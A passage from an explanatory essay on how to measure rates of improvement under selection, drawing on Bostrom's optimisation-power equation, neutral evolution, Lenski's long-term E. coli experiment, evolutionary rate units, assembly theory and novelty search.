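The philosopher Nick Bostrom put a rate into the definition itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he writes

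rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ⁄ recalcitrance

where optimisation power is roughly the amount of skilled effort going into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. *What is optimization power, formally?* complains that this is an empty definition, which explains one vague term by others that are just as vague.

Bostrom's equation has the same form as the law that electric current equals voltage divided by resistance. That law is useful because physicists can measure voltage and resistance separately and then predict the current. Bostrom's equation would be equally useful if somebody could measure effort and recalcitrance without looking at the growth. Until then it fits any observation, since rapid growth could mean either great effort or low recalcitrance.

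*What is optimization power, formally?* recommends the theory of computational complexity, which studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Counting steps also shows that recalcitrance, the resistance to improvement, depends on the method as well as the problem, because cumulative search finds 100 ones in far fewer steps than blind search does. If a system finds a better method, its recalcitrance and its optimisation power both change, so the two are not separate quantities.

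## Telling improvement from mere change

A rate in bits per generation relies on a criterion of success, since without one there are no bits to count. Without a criterion, we could still measure how many digits or genes change per generation, but that rate can be high even when nothing gets better.

Suppose a process flips one randomly chosen digit of a string every generation and keeps every flip. No process that flips at most one digit per generation can change the string faster. A string with many ones is more likely to lose a one than to gain one, so the number of ones moves, on average, a fifth of the way towards five each generation. A string that starts with ten ones averages 9 ones after one generation, 8.2 after two and about 5.5 after ten. In the long run the process averages 1.08 bits, the same as a coin tosser.

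The cumulative searcher keeps a flip only if it adds a one. It climbs from five ones to ten in an average of 22.8 trials, making five changes, and then stops changing. Judged by rate of change over those trials, the wandering string is more than four times as fast.

Measuring the rate of *gain* is better, but still not enough. If the wandering string starts as ten zeros, its average score rises from 0 bits to 1.08 without any selection, because nearly all strings are better than the worst one.

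### Neutral mutations

Something similar happens to DNA. In 1968, Motoo Kimura argued that most molecular changes that spread through populations are *neutral*, meaning they don't affect survival or reproduction. They spread by drift at a predictable rate.

Take a population of N organisms with one copy of a gene each, and let u be the probability that a copy acquires a new neutral mutation in a given generation. The population then produces N × u such mutations per generation. Eventually, every copy of the gene will descend from just one of today's N copies. Neutral mutations don't affect which copy that is, so each new one has a probability of 1/N of taking over. Therefore

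rate at which neutral mutations take over = N × u × 1/N = u

A larger population produces more neutral mutations, but each is less likely to spread to the whole population, so population size doesn't affect the rate of change. DNA can therefore keep changing at the mutation rate indefinitely without any improvement.

A neutral mutation that takes over a population of 100,000 is worth zero bits. One of the 100,000 copies had to win, so the correction for picking out the winner afterwards cancels the 16.6 bits that the takeover would otherwise be worth. A beneficial mutation that takes over can keep the same 16.6 bits if a separate test shows that it has an advantage.

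### Lenski's bacteria

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that allows such tests. He started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium with a limited supply of glucose. Before the next transfer, the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes log₂100 (about 6.6) generations. The researchers also freeze samples every 500 generations. They can thaw the ancestor and grow it in competition with its descendants to measure the descendants' fitness relative to the ancestor.

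In *Genome evolution and adaptation in a long-term experiment with Escherichia coli*, Barrick, Yu and colleagues (2009) compared the pace of genetic change in one population with its gains in fitness. A bacterium from generation 2,000 had 6 mutations, one from generation 10,000 had 28, and one from generation 20,000 had 45. Mutations accumulated at a nearly constant rate, while fitness gains slowed sharply.

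A constant rate is what Kimura's theory predicts for neutral mutations, so perhaps a few early mutations did all the good and the rest were neutral. Barrick and colleagues give four reasons to reject this:

1. Some mutations, called *synonymous*, change a gene without changing the protein it codes for, so they are usually neutral. None of the 26 single-letter mutations inside genes was synonymous. The probability of that is 0.07% if mutations fall at random.
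2. Of 14 mutated genes that researchers checked in the other eleven populations, 12 had also mutated in at least one of them, and three had mutated in all eleven. Yet only about 1% of all genes had mutated in the population under study.
3. Nearly all the mutations in early samples also appeared in later ones, whereas drift would have left many that never took over.
4. Researchers tested the effects of changes in nine of the genes or regions by competing strains that differed only there. In eight cases the change was an advantage, of between 0.4% and 13%.

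Beneficial mutations kept spreading at a steady pace, but later ones helped less. Even a count that includes only improvements can therefore be a poor measure of how much a population has improved.

Genetic change later sped up. By generation 26,500, some of the bacteria had a damaged copy of *mutT*, a gene that helps prevent copying errors, and their mutation rate was about 70 times higher. A bacterium from generation 40,000 had about 610 mutations that the one from generation 20,000 lacked. Most of these were probably neutral, since 83 were synonymous, slightly more than the roughly 72 expected by chance. Anyone who measured progress by changes in DNA would have concluded that evolution was over 13 times as fast as before.

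### Fitness without a ceiling

Do the slowing gains in fitness mean that the bacteria are approaching a limit? Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski addressed this in 2013 by comparing two curves. Write w for average fitness relative to the ancestor, t for the number of generations, and a and b for constants chosen to fit the data:

hyperbola: w = 1 + a × t ⁄ (t + b)

power law: w = (1 + b × t)ᵃ

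The hyperbola levels off at 1 + a, while the power law slows down but never stops rising. If the power law's exponent is 0.1, each tenfold increase in time eventually multiplies fitness by about 1.26. According to Lenski's *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017), the power law fits better and, when fitted to only the early data, accurately predicts much later fitness. He also describes a simple model that produces the power law, in which beneficial mutations compete and help less in fitter bacteria. Fitness could still have a ceiling far beyond the data.

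Later results are consistent with slow but continuing gains. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that every population was still adapting after 61,500 generations. One population had also evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the medium from the start.

A fitter strain can still be worse in some ways, however. *The stagnation paradox* warns that a strain can beat its ancestor in competition without growing faster than it when each is grown alone. The evolved populations yield fewer but larger cells than the ancestor when grown separately. Judged by the number of cells, the same 73,500 generations made the bacteria worse.

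### Darwins and haldanes

Palaeontologists can't thaw an ancestor, so they often measure how fast the size of a tooth or bone changes. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a unit for this in 1949, the *darwin*, which is a change by a factor of e (about 2.718) per million years:

rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) ⁄ interval in millions of years

where x₁ is the average size at the start and x₂ the average size at the end. The *haldane*, a later unit, is a change of one standard deviation per generation, so it compares the change with the ordinary variation between individuals.

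Darwins and haldanes measure how fast a trait changes, regardless of whether the change is useful. If a species' teeth lengthen from 10 mm to 11 mm over a million years, the rate is ln 1.1, or 0.095 darwins. If a generation lasts five years and the standard deviation is 5% of tooth length, the teeth have changed by 1.9 standard deviations in 200,000 generations, which is about 0.00001 haldanes.

Rates in both units also depend on the length of time over which they are measured. In 1983, the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compared 521 rates of evolution and found that they were much lower over longer intervals. Selection experiments lasting a few years averaged tens of thousands of darwins, while fossil lineages studied over millions of years averaged less than a tenth of a darwin.

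The main reason is that changes in opposite directions cancel out. The wandering string flips one digit every generation, but many digits flip back, so after 100 generations it differs from the original in only about five digits. Its apparent rate over that period is 0.05 digits per generation. Over 1,000 generations, the apparent rate falls to 0.005.

Critics of Gingerich's comparison, including Stephen Jay Gould, pointed out that part of the pattern follows from how rates are calculated. A rate is a change divided by an interval, so if the changes are all of similar size, the rates must fall as the intervals get longer. Very high rates also can't last, since at 1,000 darwins a tooth would grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ in a million years. These are good reasons not to treat the pattern as a law of nature, but they also support comparing rates only over similar intervals.

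Within a single lineage, the way the measured rate varies with the length of the interval can still be informative. If a trait changes steadily in one direction, the rate is the same over any interval. If the trait wanders at random without limits, making the interval 100 times as long cuts the rate to about a tenth. If it hovers around a fixed value, the rate falls to about a hundredth. Gingerich used these differences to distinguish steady trends from random wandering and from standing still. But even a steady trend need not be an improvement, since mutations can gradually degrade a gene that its carriers no longer need.

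### The Red Queen

A population can also improve constantly and have nothing to show for it. In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, within many groups of organisms, those that had already existed for a long time were about as likely to die out in the next million years as newer ones. He suggested that species keep adapting, but so do their competitors, predators and parasites, so none gets any safer. He named this idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. (The evidence is not conclusive, because a constant risk of extinction is also what we would expect if species died out through random accidents.)

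Suppose a ten-digit string succeeds by matching a target, and one random digit of the target changes each generation, as a parasite might evolve to evade its host's defences. A population starts with a perfect match and corrects the new mismatch every generation. After 1,000 generations it has made 1,000 improvements, but its score is still 10 bits.

This population's string flips one random digit every generation, as the wandering string does. The difference is in the target, so nobody could tell which of the two was adapting by looking only at the strings or measuring how fast they change.

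Whether the population has improved depends on which target we use. Against today's target, today's string scores 10 bits and its ancestor would average 1.08. Against the original target, these scores are reversed. If we score each string against the target of its own time, both score 10 bits. Lenski's experiment largely avoids this ambiguity because the medium stays the same and the frozen ancestor provides a fixed opponent.

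### Evolutionary activity

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard, who study artificial life, tried to detect adaptation without specifying what organisms are adapting to. Their *evolutionary activity* statistics track the components of a system, such as species or variants of a gene. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a version that adds up each species' population over its lifetime, so a species that averages 50 members for 200 generations has an activity of 10,000.

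Drift can also make a variant common, so Bedau and his colleagues run the same model a second time with selection switched off, and call this run a *neutral shadow*. They subtract the activity that variants accumulate in the shadow run from the total in the original run, and treat the excess as evidence of adaptation.

We can express the same comparison as optimisation power. If only one variant in 1,000 reaches an activity of 10,000 in the shadow run, a variant that reaches it in the real run scores about 10 bits. The baseline is evolution without selection, and the criterion of success is persistence in large numbers. Bedau and Packard avoid stating what makes a variant persist, but still rank variants by how well they persist.

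The criterion isn't circular, because the excess can be zero. The wandering string, for example, would show none, since its shadow run would be identical. But the statistics can miss adaptation when variants replace each other quickly, as in the population that chases a moving target, where each version of the string lasts only one generation.

Bedau applied the statistics to several models, including Tierra, in which computer programs copy themselves and compete for resources. According to *An Ecolab Perspective*, none of the models reached the most open-ended of four classes of behaviour, while the fossil record of the past half-billion years or so clearly did. Nobody can rerun the history of life without selection, which weakens the fossil result. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) adds that classifying a system as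 open-ended doesn't explain how it became so.

One computer model, Geb, does pass the test for open-ended evolution, which is based on persistence. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, judge Geb by different criteria and say that it doesn't seem to approach the diversity or complexity of nature.

### Assembly theory

*Assembly theory* is an attempt to measure selection from a collection of objects alone, without knowing what they do. *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution* (Sharma, Czégel and colleagues, 2023) defines an object's *assembly index* as the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, where anything made along the way can be reused.

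The all-ones string has an index of 4. We join two ones, join two copies of that pair to make four ones, join two copies of the four to make eight, and add the original pair to make ten. The irregular string 0110100111 has an index of 6 because it contains less repetition.

A single complicated object might arise by luck, but a large number of identical ones is much harder to explain that way. Sharma and colleagues therefore combine the index with the number of copies:

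assembly = sum of e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) ⁄ N over all kinds of object i

where aᵢ is the assembly index of kind i, nᵢ is how many copies of it there are, and N is the total number of objects. Kinds with only one copy contribute nothing.

Counting copies is informative for the same reason that 30 coin tosses became informative when the next 30 repeated them exactly. Repetition is evidence that some process reproduces the pattern, but not that the pattern is good for anything. Suppose one flask contains 100 copies of the all-ones string and another contains 100 copies of 0110100111. Their assembly values are about 54 and 399, so the irregular string appears to involve over seven times as much selection, even if the aim was to make ones. A flask of 100 all-zeros strings would have the same assembly value as the flask of all-ones strings.

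In *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, Sharma and colleagues simulated two ways of joining chains of identical units. At each step, the undirected process joined two random chains, while the directed process joined the newest chain to a random one. The directed process made more complex chains and explored a smaller share of the possibilities, a combination that Sharma and colleagues regard as the signature of selection. But it favoured the newest chain whether or not that chain was better at anything, and they say explicitly that they don't model the differences in function that selection might act on.

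*Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* (Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues, 2025) defines selection broadly enough to include differences in the speed of chemical reactions. By that definition, a chemical that forms faster than another is selected for, even if neither copies itself. This definition is much broader than selection in descent with modification, and broader still than improvement.

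In *Will the assembly theory imbroglio do anything for evolution?*, Philip Ball reports that the 2023 paper on assembly theory offended many scientists and baffled others. The most persistent critics are the computer scientist Hector Zenil and his colleagues. In *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024), they argue that the assembly index does much the same as existing methods of compressing files, which replace repeated data with references to earlier copies, and that it doesn't explain selection. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) argues that an older measure of information makes the index unnecessary.

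Kempes and colleagues reply that the index differs from the usual compression measures for some strings and is harder to compute. They also say it was never meant to approximate the length of the shortest computer program for an object. Their example is a chain molecule that spells out the first 100 digits of the number e. A short program can calculate those digits, but without a computer to run it, building the molecule chemically would take almost as much work as building a random chain.

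This is a good answer to the claim that the index is *identical* to a compression measure. It is less effective against the claim that the index approximates one, since an approximation can differ in particular cases. A new measure of complexity also doesn't have to be a measure of selection. The better evidence for the theory is experimental. Kempes and colleagues report that molecules with an index above 15 have so far been found only in samples from living things. This suggests that the index could help in the search for life, though the threshold depends on which samples researchers have tested.

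*The Physics of Causation* (2026) describes assembly as the total amount of selection "among causal possibilities" needed to generate and maintain a system's objects. The new formula still includes only objects with more than one copy, so it applies a criterion, even though the description sounds like a count of possibilities without one. The criterion is abundance, as it is for evolutionary activity, and assembly gives extra weight to objects that take many steps to build.

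### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley made a more direct attempt to do without an objective. They used mutation and selection to evolve small neural networks as controllers for simulated robots, which had to find their way through a maze to a goal. The usual approach is to reward robots that finish close to the goal. But in a maze with dead ends near the goal, this can trap the search, because a robot has to move away from the goal before it can reach it.

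*Novelty search* instead rewards a robot for finishing somewhere new. The reward is

novelty of x = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours

where x is the place where the robot finishes, and the neighbours are the finishing places of other robots in the current population and in an archive of earlier novel ones. For comparison, Lehman and Stanley also ran the same evolutionary program with rewards assigned at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

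| Maze | Reward for novelty | Reward for closeness to the goal | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

In the medium maze, novelty search tested an average of 18,274 robots before one reached the goal, while a search that rewarded closeness to the goal tested 56,334. In the hard maze, the novelty search runs that succeeded tested an average of 35,109 robots.

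The baseline runs, which used random rewards, solved the hard maze 10% of the time, so a solution counts as about 3.3 bits of optimisation. This estimate is rough because it is based on four successes. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better than the baseline, so a search can have exactly the right objective and still not benefit from it.

Novelty is itself a criterion of success, because it ranks robots, so these results don't show that success needs no criterion. Somebody still has to decide which differences count. Lehman and Stanley compared finishing places because they cared about reaching a particular place. When they instead counted robots as different only if they finished at different distances from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Without the outer walls, robots could always find new places to stop in the empty space outside, and novelty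 search hardly ever solved the maze.

The goal also determined which runs counted as successes. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search has to check each robot against the goal to determine when to stop. Without that check, it could go on for ever producing robots that finish in slightly different places, which they admit would be "underwhelming" to a human observer. But the experiments do show that the criterion used to guide a search can differ from the one used to judge its results, and that the search can work better when they differ.

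### Checking a claimed rate

Suppose somebody claims that the cumulative searcher gains bits quickly when it starts from a string with five ones. We can check such a claim in four steps.

1. **Name the criterion.** Here, more ones are better. For an evolving population with changing rivals, this step includes saying which environment and which opponents to use.
2. **Run a neutral comparison.** The wandering string makes the same random flips but keeps all of them. Starting from five ones, or 0.68 bits, it averages 1.08 bits after 23 flips, while the cumulative searcher averages 8.53. Selection therefore accounts for about 7.5 bits.
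3. **Fix the interval.** Over 23 trials, 7.5 bits is 0.32 bits per trial. Over 1,000 trials, the searcher's lead is 8.9 bits, but the rate is only 0.009 bits per trial, because the searcher ran out of improvements long before. The unit of time needs fixing too. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* re-analyses Lenski's data both per daily growth cycle and per generation, to see whether the choice changes the conclusion.
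4. **State the cost per trial.** The cumulative searcher pays for one flip and one comparison. Novelty search also has to compare each robot with its archive, which can grow without limit. When Lehman and Stanley capped the archive at 250 robots, novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, after an average of 38,324 trials. That is slightly more trials than before (though the difference could easily be chance), but each trial needed fewer comparisons once the archive was full.
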